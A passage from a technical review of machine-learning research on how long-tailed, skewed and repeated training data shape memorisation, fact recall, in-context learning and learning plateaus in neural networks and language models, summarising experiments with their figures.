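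The result is summarised as an exposure multiplier. If a BF16 model needs 10 exposures to recall half the facts and an NVFP4 model needs 13, the multiplier at that level is 1.3. The published figures are averages over recall levels from 20% to 80%.

| Comparison of NVFP4 with BF16 | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Multiplier after equal training | 1.32 | 1.52 |
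| The same, with both models tested in BF16 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Multiplier at equal validation loss | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| The same, with both models tested in BF16 | 1.21 | 1.11 |

Testing both models in BF16 removes rounding errors during the test, so any remaining difference between them reflects what they learned. After equal training, the multiplier is clearly above 1 in both experiments. At equal loss, the evidence is weaker in web text, where the multiplier is 1.11 with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.26, which includes 1.

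Lu and Zhang used models with at most 96.6 million parameters and emulated the 4-bit arithmetic on an ordinary graphics card. They tested only AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and prompted the models with wording from the training text. NVIDIA has trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 with a loss close to that of an 8-bit version, but a similar loss does not show how many rare facts such a model learns.

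### Why the average loss hides the gap

When the models trained only on biographies, the validation text mentioned each person in proportion to how often they appeared in training. Half of its facts were about people seen 256 times, and another quarter were about people seen 128 times. Both models predicted these facts well. NVFP4 raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 on facts seen one to four times, but by at most 0.07 on facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 when every fact counted equally, but 0.04 when facts were weighted by frequency. Words that all the biographies share reduced the average difference further.

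Lu and Zhang show that this follows whenever low precision delays every fact by the same factor. The extra loss a delay causes on a fact depends on how steeply the loss on that fact is still falling. The loss on frequent facts has already levelled off, so a delay barely changes it, and these facts carry most of the weight in the average. In the web-text experiment, the validation loss did not reflect the facts simply because the held-out text contained none of the biographies.

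### Where the cost comes from

Part of the harm comes from rounding errors in the gradients. When Lu and Zhang used 4-bit arithmetic only to compute gradients, the validation loss rose by only 0.1%, but the multiplier was 1.13. Adding random noise of similar size and shape to BF16 gradients gave a multiplier of 1.11.

Noise makes gradients look larger, so Adam divides by a larger number and takes smaller steps. It also makes the useful part of each update smaller relative to the random part. Lu and Zhang separated these effects by adding noise to only one of Adam's two running averages, at twice the level of the NVFP4 errors. The smaller steps acted like a lower learning rate, and the harm they caused faded as training went on. The randomness in the updates caused about two thirds of the harm, and its effect lasted to the end of training. Raising the learning rate did not remove the harm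 from either this noise or NVFP4.

Fixes that bring the loss back down do less to restore recall. A version of NVIDIA's published training recipe, which keeps some layers in higher precision, closed 60% of the loss gap but removed only 42% of the increase in exposures needed to learn a fact, measured on a logarithmic scale. Switching to BF16 for the last fifth of training did not improve recall of rare facts that the model had seen only before the switch. Because the number of exposures needed rises by roughly the same factor at every frequency, Lu and Zhang suggest showing the model fact-rich text more often by that factor, though they have not tested how this would affect its other abilities.

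## Whether a long tail makes models memorise or use context

Training on a long tail can lead a model to store rare examples in its parameters. It can also lead the model to take answers from its context, meaning the text in its current input, and retain little about the rare items. Experiments show both effects, under different conditions.

### Why examples seen once are worth storing

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argues that long-tailed data can make memorisation necessary. Machine learning courses usually present memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, since a model that fits every oddity in its training data may do worse on new cases.

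In this argument, each category is a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, differ by species, viewpoint and background. When many subgroups are rare, many of them appear only once in the training set. If the model can't infer that one example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label to get it right, and doing so also helps it label later examples from the same subgroup. A single example isn't enough to tell which subgroups will come up again and which almost never will, so the most accurate learner memorises all of these labels.

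Feldman measures memorisation by comparing models trained with and without a given example:

memorisation = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

If 95% of models trained with a picture label it correctly, and 20% of models trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.75. A typical picture scores near zero because models can learn to label it from the other pictures.

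The main theorem gives the cost of failing to memorise. Let τ₁ be the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once among N training examples. Then

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of seen-once examples the model gets wrong

If a model gets all the subgroups seen once wrong, the last term is the total probability of those subgroups. The full theorem adds similar terms for subgroups seen twice or more.

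A small case adapted from Feldman shows why the learner can't be selective. Suppose half of 1,000 training examples come from uncommon subgroups and half from extremely rare ones.

| Type of subgroup | Number | Frequency of each | Expected number seen once | Their share of future cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Extremely rare | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

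Storing all 684 labels lets the model handle another 18.5% of future cases. Almost all of this gain comes from 184 of them. A learner given the true frequencies could skip the other 500 and lose almost none of the gain, but all 684 look equally rare in the training data.

The need to memorise depends on how many subgroups have a frequency near 1/N, not on skew itself. With 50,000 subgroups at α = 1 and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and that τ₁ is about 0.47/N. These subgroups therefore make up about 8% of future cases, and guessing between two labels on them would add 4 percentage points to a minimum error of 8.5%. Under uniform sampling from the same 50,000 subgroups, those seen once would make up 37% of future cases, so failing to memorise would add much more error. Feldman proves that if no subgroup has a frequency near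 1/N, ignoring the examples seen once adds almost no error.

### Experiments on images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on three standard image collections. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per collection, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained with each example to those trained without it. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain without each example in turn. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

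They then searched for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large. Removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy, so the memorised images mainly helped the model classify similar images, as the theory predicts. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, which exaggerates the benefit. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those were similar images from different sources.

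A more direct test is to prevent memorisation during training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this with an image model trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with some classes deliberately made rare. When a penalty suppressed memorisation, the model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Its performance on larger classes sometimes improved.

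Privacy methods that limit how much any one example can affect a model also reduce its accuracy. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

### When the rare example is wrong

A label seen only once may be a mistake. Feldman extends the theorem to this case by multiplying the added error from not storing a label by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. With two possible labels and a 90% chance that the given one is right, the margin is 0.8, so storing it still brings 80% of the benefit it would bring in clean data. But when a mislabelled example comes from a common subgroup, the other examples reveal the right label, and storing the wrong one can do harm.

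Memorised errors don't always damage a model's skills. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on four-digit addition and two-step relational questions, with some wrong answers mixed in. The models still computed the intermediate results even when they gave a memorised wrong answer. Disrupting this reasoning also made the models worse at recalling the memorised answers.

The damage can be greater when the data contain a misleading shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) finds that a model can drive its training loss to zero by combining the shortcut with memorisation. Learning then stops before the model finds the more meaningful pattern.

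### When a model can combine rare parts

The theory also assumes that the model can't infer the rare label from the rest of the data, which is true of arbitrary facts but often false for skills.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a case in between, where a model has to memorise rare features but can then combine them in new ways. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, every feature has a fixed value and the label is the sum of the values present. If the label is 9 and the example contains one rare feature and two common ones already known to be worth 3 and 4, the rare feature must be worth 2. The model can learn this value from a single example, and can then predict the label when that feature first appears with another rare feature whose value it has learned.

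When the labels have no noise and α is above 1, this method provably recovers nearly all the features in the training data. The remaining error falls with the number of examples at the same rate as in the seen-once model, apart from logarithmic factors. With noisy labels, the proof requires α above 2, and each feature seen only once adds an error roughly proportional to the noise variance.

Skew is useful here because it makes rare features less likely to appear in the same example. If most examples contain at most one rare feature, the model can find that feature's value by subtraction. In the simulations, errors were higher at α = 1, where rare features appeared together more often. This resembles Wang and colleagues' argument about problems with one rare skill, although here the model only has to add.

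Zhou and colleagues then trained small networks to add the values of three pictures. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other writing systems, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and shown only once. The test included pairs of these characters that the networks had never seen together.

| Network | Test loss, with memorisation | Test loss, with memorisation suppressed |
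|---|---|---|
| Processes each picture separately, then combines the results with a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes each picture separately, then adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Mixes the pictures from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The network that mixed the pictures had also memorised its training data but could not reuse what it had stored. The results therefore support memorisation only for networks that can treat a rare item as a separate part. They also leave some doubt about the cause, because Zhou and colleagues suppressed memorisation with a strong penalty on large parameters, which may hinder other kinds of learning.

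### How much a model must store

Feldman's theorem is about labels, but a model may have to retain much more of a rare example than its label. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calculates how much for a model that must recognise members of a cluster of similar points after seeing n of them, each described by d numbers. With one example, the model can't tell which details are typical of the cluster and which are accidental, so it has to keep many of both. The paper measures, in bits, how much accidental detail the model keeps.

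For points in a bell-shaped distribution around an unknown centre, the minimum memorisation is proportional to d/n, so having five examples instead of one reduces it to a fifth. For clusters whose members share certain fixed yes-or-no features, the minimum is proportional to d/2^(2n), apart from logarithmic factors, and the same change reduces it to 1/256. In a long-tailed mixture, the clusters with the fewest examples add the most to the total. More examples of a rare cluster therefore reduce memorisation without reducing accuracy.

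### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measure memorisation through compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. They use a reference model trained on more data to estimate how much of this saving comes from general knowledge of the language, and attribute the rest to memorisation of that particular text.

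To find the most a model can memorise, researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however many sequences they added. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

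If the same figure holds for an 8-billion-parameter model, its capacity is about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. That is roughly two thousand times its capacity, so the model can't store most of the text word for word.

The measured capacity depends on the experiment. According to Morris and colleagues, an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar random-data test to another set of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter when fine-tuning a small model through an adapter (a small set of added parameters). In several of these studies, capacity still grows roughly in proportion to model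 size.

These are also maximums after heavy repetition. In the main experiment, training lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so a model trained on 8 million sequences saw each one about 250 times. It still stored only a little over half as much as the same model did from smaller datasets. A model may therefore never store a fact that appears a few times in ordinary training text, even if it has room for it.

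On web text, memorisation of particular passages rose as the dataset grew, then fell once the model reached its capacity and began to learn more general patterns. In a 20-million-parameter model trained beyond its capacity on mostly English text, the documents with the rarest words were generally the most memorised. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

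This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that models lose rare facts, because the measure excludes whatever a general model could already predict. A Japanese sentence in an English dataset therefore leaves much more to memorise than an ordinary English one. An unusual token is also a distinctive cue for the text that follows it. The researchers had removed duplicate passages, so extra copies don't explain the result. The experiment did not test whether the model knew the facts in these passages.

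### Learning to use the context

A long tail can also teach a model to rely less on its parameters. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a new category or task from examples in the input, without changing the parameters. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested which features of training data produce this ability.

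The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters in 1,623 classes with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight labelled characters, then a ninth to label. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight examples belonged to the same class as the ninth, and another three belonged to a second class. This imitates ordinary text, where a rare name often appears several times in one document and then not for a long while. Labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the model could answer a bursty sequence either from memory or by copying the label from the context.

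Two tests separated these strategies. The test of in-context learning used two classes that the model had never seen, with labels reassigned in each sequence, so guessing was right 50% of the time. The test of what the model had stored used familiar classes whose labels did not appear in the context, and guessing was usually right 1 time in 1,600.

In-context learning emerged only when the data had many classes and each class's appearances were clustered. When 90% of sequences had this clustering, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced memorisation. Expanding the collection to 12,800 classes by rotating and flipping the characters strengthened both effects. Giving each class several possible labels or more varied drawings also increased in-context learning. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes sequences step by step, never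 learned to use the context when trained on the same data.

In all these experiments, the classes appeared equally often, and no model did well on both tests. The researchers then varied the Zipf exponent, α, using 12,800 classes. At α = 0, the model used the context but had not memorised the labels. As α increased, it memorised the ten most common classes better and became worse at using the context. Near α = 1, it did well on both tests.

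The class frequencies may explain this. At α = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of draws, so the model sees them often, but most draws still come from rare classes. At α = 2, the top ten account for about 94%, so a model that has memorised them seldom needs the context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues note that the best exponent may differ in other training set-ups, so the match with ordinary language could be a coincidence.

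The result only partly supports skewed training data. At every exponent, the model scored at chance on the storage test for classes outside the top ten, so it never learned their labels. It could label an unfamiliar class only when the context supplied the answer, as retrieval does for rare facts. In-context learning was also strong under uniform sampling when there were many classes. Skew let the model combine in-context learning with stored knowledge of the most common classes.

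These models labelled pictures, and real text is less orderly. *Contrast Matters* (2026) applies the idea to text by fine-tuning language models with context examples that vary in how closely they relate to the target. It finds that a model needs contrast between the examples to learn from them properly. Without it, the model may copy their labels indiscriminately.

### Whether the ability lasts

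In-context learning can fade with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained models on data where a model could answer correctly either by recalling stored labels or by using the context. The models often learned to use the context first, then shifted to recalling stored labels while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) also reports this fading, in a study of how models move between algorithms during training.

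How much a model ends up relying on memorisation or context depends on the data. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning lasted when the context contained the same example as the question, rather than another of the same class. How examples repeat also affects how soon learning begins, which the next section covers.

Architecture can also affect whether a model memorises or uses context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the Omniglot experiment with only bursty sequences and finds the same early rise and gradual decline in context use. Models that gained layers during training, or reused the same layers repeatedly, relied more on context than ordinary models of the same effective depth. The models that reused layers sometimes memorised fewer labels as a result,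 while the one that gained layers appeared to keep the ability to do both.

A model trained on enough different tasks may never switch to memorising them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) compares training on 10 tasks with training on 100. Training loss fell in both cases. Loss on new tasks rose with 10 training tasks, as the model memorised them, but fell steadily with 100.

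*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates a threshold of about 7,000 tasks for its set-up. Below it, models first learned a general solution and later began to memorise individual tasks. The delay between the two grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tasks, so it was about four times as long at 5,250 tasks as at 3,500. The threshold is extrapolated from this growing delay. It may be higher for skewed data, because a long list of tasks adds less variety when most of them rarely appear.

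## How frequent items shorten the delay before learning starts

A model can spend much of its training on a plateau where it learns hardly any facts. Skewed data can shorten the plateau, and when training is short, this may matter more than showing the model every fact equally often. The clearest evidence comes from Zucchet and colleagues, who trained models on invented biographies and controlled how often each person appeared.

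### Three phases of learning facts

The researchers trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of up to 256,000 people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, none of which the model could work out from the others. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, 20 for training on a given person and five for testing. Every biography used a new selection of templates in a new order, so the model was trained on each fact many times but could not pass the test by memorising sentences.

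The researchers measured the loss only on the words that state an attribute, such as a birthplace. A model can reduce this loss to a certain level by learning only how common each birthplace is. To get below that level, it has to learn something about particular people.

The model quickly learned overall frequencies, then stalled, and only later began to learn about individuals. During the stall, its loss matched that of a model with no knowledge of individuals. The same three phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network.

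The plateau grew longer almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so the model seems to need a certain number of exposures per person before it can start learning. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model has to see several biographies of the same person to learn that attributes belong to individuals.

### What forms during the plateau

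Although the loss hardly moves during the plateau, the model is changing. To recall a fact, it has to complete three steps:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name into one place.
2. The feed-forward layers look up what the model has stored under that name.
3. A late attention layer carries the right attribute to the position where the model must predict it.

Researchers call a group of components that work together like this a circuit. Until the third step works, the model learns slowly. When it predicts the wrong city, training adjusts whatever contributed to the prediction. If attention is spread over the whole biography, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words and little reaches the name. Once attention links the prediction to the name, the correction reaches the layers that store the fact. The model uses the same circuit for every person, so training on people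 who appear often can help it learn about those who appear rarely.

To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several stages. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but made it use the attention patterns of one saved copy while it learned everything else. When that copy came from after the reference model's plateau, the new model had no plateau.

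Patterns from early in training had the opposite effect, and those from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than an untrained model's. At that stage, the model attends mainly to the words that show which attribute comes next. These words are enough to predict how common each answer is, but attention to them directs corrections away from the name.

The transplant shows that attention causes the delay, but not which attention layer is responsible. The only evidence for the third step is a correlation, in which attention from attributes to names rises during the plateau. The first step takes only a few hundred training steps to develop, so it is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

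### A shorter plateau against slower storage

Skew shortens the plateau but slows the phase that follows. The most frequent people largely determine how long the plateau lasts, because the model can build the circuit from their biographies. After that, the rarest people slow average progress, because the model learns about them last. Uniform sampling should therefore be best once the circuit exists.

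The amount of practice varies greatly. The following figures are for 64,000 people and the standard training run of 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step.

| Zipf exponent | Average exposures for the 1,000 most frequent people | Exposures for the rarest person |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 32 | 32 |
| α = 0.7 | about 540 | about 10 |
| α = 1 | about 1,320 | about 3 |

In the experiments, the plateau was shortest at α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. A steeper skew lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

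Some skew helped when training was short or the population was large, even though the final test was balanced. In those cases, the plateau takes up more of the run, so skew saves more time by shortening the plateau than it loses by slowing storage. The best α therefore rose with the number of people and fell with the number of training steps, and with enough training a nearly uniform mix works best.

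Zucchet and colleagues expect the benefit to matter for large language models, because most people appear only rarely in the training data. But ordinary text contains many kinds of facts that could train the same circuit, so a large model may leave this plateau early in training even if most facts are rare.

In a simpler kind of skew, one group of "celebrities" appears more often than everyone else, and the rest appear equally often. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported in 2023 that adding celebrities to invented biographies helped models. Zucchet and colleagues found that celebrities who appeared 2 to 16 times as often as other people helped about as much as a power law. The effect may have been larger in the earlier study, where each ordinary person had only one biography.

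### Starting with a subset

If the two phases need different data, a developer can change the mix from one phase to the next. Zucchet and colleagues trained models first on a subset of people and then on everyone equally. These models stored more facts than models trained on any fixed power law they tried, especially when the population was large.

With 128,000 people, the model that started on a subset reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 of these people throughout learned 97.7% of their attributes, which comes to 63.3% when the test covers all 128,000. Starting on a subset therefore did more than concentrate practice on people the model could learn.

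The best settings for the largest populations were at the edge of the tested range, so better schedules may exist. The length of the first stage was also fixed in advance. A developer could instead switch stages when the plateau ends, but a model trained on ordinary text may go through many plateaus at different times, which would make it hard to tell when to switch.

Extra training after the main run can also help with rare people. In one experiment, 8,000 celebrities appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000 people. The model correctly predicted about half of the ordinary people's attributes, and further training on those people alone raised this to nearly 70%. Further training on entirely new people instead made the model lose much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, while it learned little about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely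 changed, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers that store the facts.

### Why one frequent item can speed up the rest

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect of a frequent item in a much simpler model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each of d numbers, and the model must apply a fixed transformation to the last vector. It has to learn both which vector to use and how to transform it.

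Let w measure how much of the transformation the model has learned, and a the extra attention score it gives to the last vector. Both start at zero. Near the start of training,

rate of change of w = (1 + a) / (T√d)

rate of change of a = w / (T√d)

Attention can't improve until the model has learned some of the transformation, and the model learns the transformation slowly while attention is spread over all T vectors. Once attention starts to improve, each speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly. The length of the plateau before this drop is proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

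Now suppose that one particular vector appears in the last position with probability p. The plateau becomes proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.25, the delay before learning starts is less than half as long as with uniform data, even when the test excludes the frequent vector. The model quickly learns how to transform that vector, which is enough to start shifting its attention to the last position. This shift then speeds up learning for all other vectors. In the long run, however, the model learns more slowly than it would with uniform data, because the other vectors appear less often.

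The researchers also trained small transformers to look up an item's partner in a list of pairs. The models learned about twice as fast when the questions favoured two particular items, and about four times as fast when the item asked about appeared several times in the list. With too much repetition, though, the models learned to answer with the most common partner in the list, a shortcut that fails when each item appears once.

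### Repetition without a meaningful head

In the biographies, the frequent items are particular people, each described in many wordings. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) tested whether exact repetition can help even when there is nothing special about the repeated examples. They trained transformers on mathematical tasks and varied the number of different examples while keeping the total number, including repeats, fixed.

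In the first task, a model receives two whole numbers between 1 and a million and must give their greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides both. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, so a model that always answers 1 would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore counted how many of the GCD values from 1 to 100 a model could predict correctly.

The second task was to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. Its possible answers are almost equally common. Models trained on about a billion examples for the first task and 600 million for the second scored as follows.

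| Different examples | GCD values correct | Models that fully learned multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 62 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 37 | 0 of 30 |
| Every example used once | 27 | 0 of 30 |

In the first row, models saw each GCD example about 42 times. Models trained on smaller sets started learning sooner but then overfitted. With one million examples, they stalled at 21 correct GCD values.

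In the multiplication task, accuracy rose in sudden steps separated by plateaus. Models that saw each example only once stayed at chance, about 3%, and none of 19 learned the task even when training was extended to two billion examples. When models trained for just as long on 100 million repeated examples, 5 of 19 learned it. The models that saw each example once might still have learned eventually, so the results show that repetition saves time but not that it is necessary.

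A third task, on matrices, gave weaker evidence. Four of the 30 models trained on repeated examples learned it, while none of the five models that saw each example only once did. Even if both methods had the same success rate of about one in eight, all five of those models would fail about half the time.

### Repeating a random subset

Repetition speeds up learning, but a small training set leads to overfitting. Charton and Kempe therefore repeated a small set of examples often and mixed them with fresh ones, which they call two-set training. For the greatest common divisor (GCD) task, they drew a quarter of the training data from 50,000 randomly chosen examples. Over 600 million training examples, each of the 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times. Models trained this way learned 67 GCD values on average, compared with 25 for models trained only on fresh examples.

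On multiplication, two-set training with unlimited fresh data succeeded in 15 of 26 runs with the best settings, while none of the 30 runs without repetition succeeded. The best settings differed between tasks, with multiplication needing a much larger repeated set.

Choosing which examples to repeat, instead of picking them at random, brought little benefit. The researchers tried small numbers, easy answers and pairs with rare, large GCDs. A random set gave up to 69 correct values when the other examples came from a pool of 100 million, while the best chosen set gave 73 and most gave fewer than 69. Repeating only examples with rare answers did not help, giving at most 67.

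Changing the whole training mix helped more than repeating a random subset. In earlier work by François Charton, models got 91 GCD values right when the numbers in the questions and the answers both followed a distribution with α = 1. This made the numbers more skewed than in random pairs and the answers less skewed, since the answers' frequencies in random pairs follow α = 2.

Two-set training worked only if repeated and fresh examples appeared in the same batches. When each batch contained just one kind, GCD models never got more than 15 values right, and multiplication models failed to learn.

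Whether repetition helps can depend on whether a model starts learning before it overfits. In another experiment, ten models each trained on 200,000 matrix examples. Six began to overfit while still on the plateau and never learned the task. The other four left the plateau, learned the task almost completely and overfitted only much later.

### Why a small dataset can be faster

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, show that the speed-up does not require a model to see examples more often. One of their tasks gives a network 20 values, each +1 or −1, and asks for the product of a hidden set of six. They trained on the entire dataset at every step, so each example was used once per step regardless of the dataset's size. A network learned from 16,384 examples in about 1,500 steps, but needed more than 2,000 when trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step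 also used fewer examples, so training on the small dataset took about a hundredth of the computation.

They attribute the speed-up to accidental patterns in a small sample, which would cancel out in a larger one. These patterns make the network's output layer grow faster, and a larger output layer sends stronger corrections to the first layer, where the network must learn which values matter. A small dataset with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the examples don't have to teach anything about the task.

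This mechanism differs from the one in the biographies, where practice on frequent people builds a circuit also needed for rare people. Liu and colleagues greatly reduced the gap by adjusting each layer's initial parameters and learning rate, which suggests that better-tuned training could bring much of the same benefit without repetition. But their experiments used small networks and artificial tasks.

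Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds a similar effect in transformers on the same kind of task. With a fixed number of training steps, adding more examples could lower accuracy. Accuracy was also low on the training examples, so the models were learning slowly rather than overfitting. When the number of steps grew with the dataset, the disadvantage shrank but did not vanish, and the larger datasets let the models learn harder versions of the task.

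### Repeated text in language models

Repetition looks much less helpful in studies of ordinary text. As Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated a small part of a training corpus and found that the loss on new text rose. They linked the damage to worse induction heads, circuits that copy patterns from the context. In the lookup task described above, by contrast, models usually form an induction head, and frequent items helped it form sooner. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) instead repeated the whole corpus and found that up to about four passes worked nearly as well as new text.

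Chudnovsky and colleagues used a design close to two-set training. In their training data, 90% of the text appeared once, and the other 10% came from a smaller pool that was repeated many times. Every model did worst at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. A model trained without repetition would reach the same loss with two thirds of the computation, so about a third was wasted. For the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, about 19% was wasted. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model of limited capacity can fit the repeated text at the expense of the rest.

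Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested models of up to 2 billion parameters and found a formula that accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. When a model with N parameters makes R passes over U different tokens, the extra loss compared with training on the same amount of fresh text is nearly proportional to

(R − 1) × N / U

So repetition does more harm when a large model makes many passes over little text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that making four passes does almost no harm. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, four passes give a value of about 0.6 in the formula and an extra loss of only about 0.01 bits per byte. A small pool repeated hundreds of times gives a far larger value, although the formula overstates the damage for such pools.

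The formula also explains why larger models tolerate less repetition of a fixed corpus. With a corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the corpus grew with the model, the best number barely changed. Models also tolerated fewer passes over code than over prose. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 model improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

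In another experiment, Chai and Xiong mixed repeated and fresh text in nine different ways and tested each mixture on web pages, code and books. Every mixture did worse than fresh text alone. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer passages made the loss slightly higher, although two-set training would lead us to expect a lower loss. The spacing of repeats had a much larger effect. Showing the model each chunk of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with returning to it on later passes.

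These results are evidence against repeating a random part of a web corpus when fresh text is available. They are weaker evidence about frequent facts that appear in new wordings, as in the biographies, because the experiments repeated exact text. The experiments also measured average loss, which would hardly change if repetition helped a model learn one uncommon skill sooner.

### Repetition in fine-tuning

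Repetition has helped much larger models during fine-tuning, which trains a finished base model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions with long chains of thought, using the same number of updates for each. They then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Olmo3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 solutions and 38% after 128 passes over 400. The researchers chose the learning rate to suit the single-pass run, so poor tuning of that run is unlikely to explain the gap.

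More repetition did not always help. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose from 8% with one pass to 29% with eight, then fell to 12% with 128. Models did best at about the point where they could predict nearly every token of their training solutions, and further repetition either didn't help or made results worse.

A large part of the benefit seems to come from learning to finish an answer. Models trained for a single pass completed only 24% of their attempts before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as training on correct ones. This fits the idea that the models mostly learned to structure and complete a long solution, although Kopiczko and colleagues suggest the incorrect solutions may have helped because they came from harder problems.

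## Experiments on skills that must be combined

The main experiments in favour of skewed data use problems that combine several skills, and they make some skills more frequent than others rather than repeating particular examples. Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on four kinds of problem, drawing the skills either uniformly or from a power law. On balanced tests, the models trained on skewed data scored higher or learned faster on all four.

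### The four tasks

The first task is arithmetic with four operations, such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3. The model must give the answer, 2, without writing any steps. The skills are effectively the numbers from 1 to 50, whose frequencies Wang and colleagues skewed with α = 1. They shuffled the numbers before ranking them so that the common ones were not simply the small ones. After training on about 10 million expressions, a model with 600 million parameters got about 82% of the test right with skewed data and 64% with uniform data, averaged over four runs. The model trained on uniform data had learned much of the task and might have caught up with longer training.

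The second task is to combine four permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. For example, 2 1 3 4 5 swaps the first two objects and 1 2 3 5 4 swaps the last two, so together they give 2 1 3 5 4. Each of the 120 possible permutations counts as a skill. A four-layer transformer had to give the combined result directly. It learned the task almost perfectly at α = 1.5, with the permutations ranked at random, but did not learn it from uniform data in the same 200,000 training steps.

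The third task uses invented facts about people. For example, if Alice's instructor is Bob and Bob's teacher is Carol, then the teacher of Alice's instructor is Carol. The skills are 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and each question chains three or four of them. A small language model learned to answer held-out questions faster at α = 1 than with uniform data, with either 20 or 50 people. The tail is short here, since even the rarest relation makes up about 1.4% of the steps.

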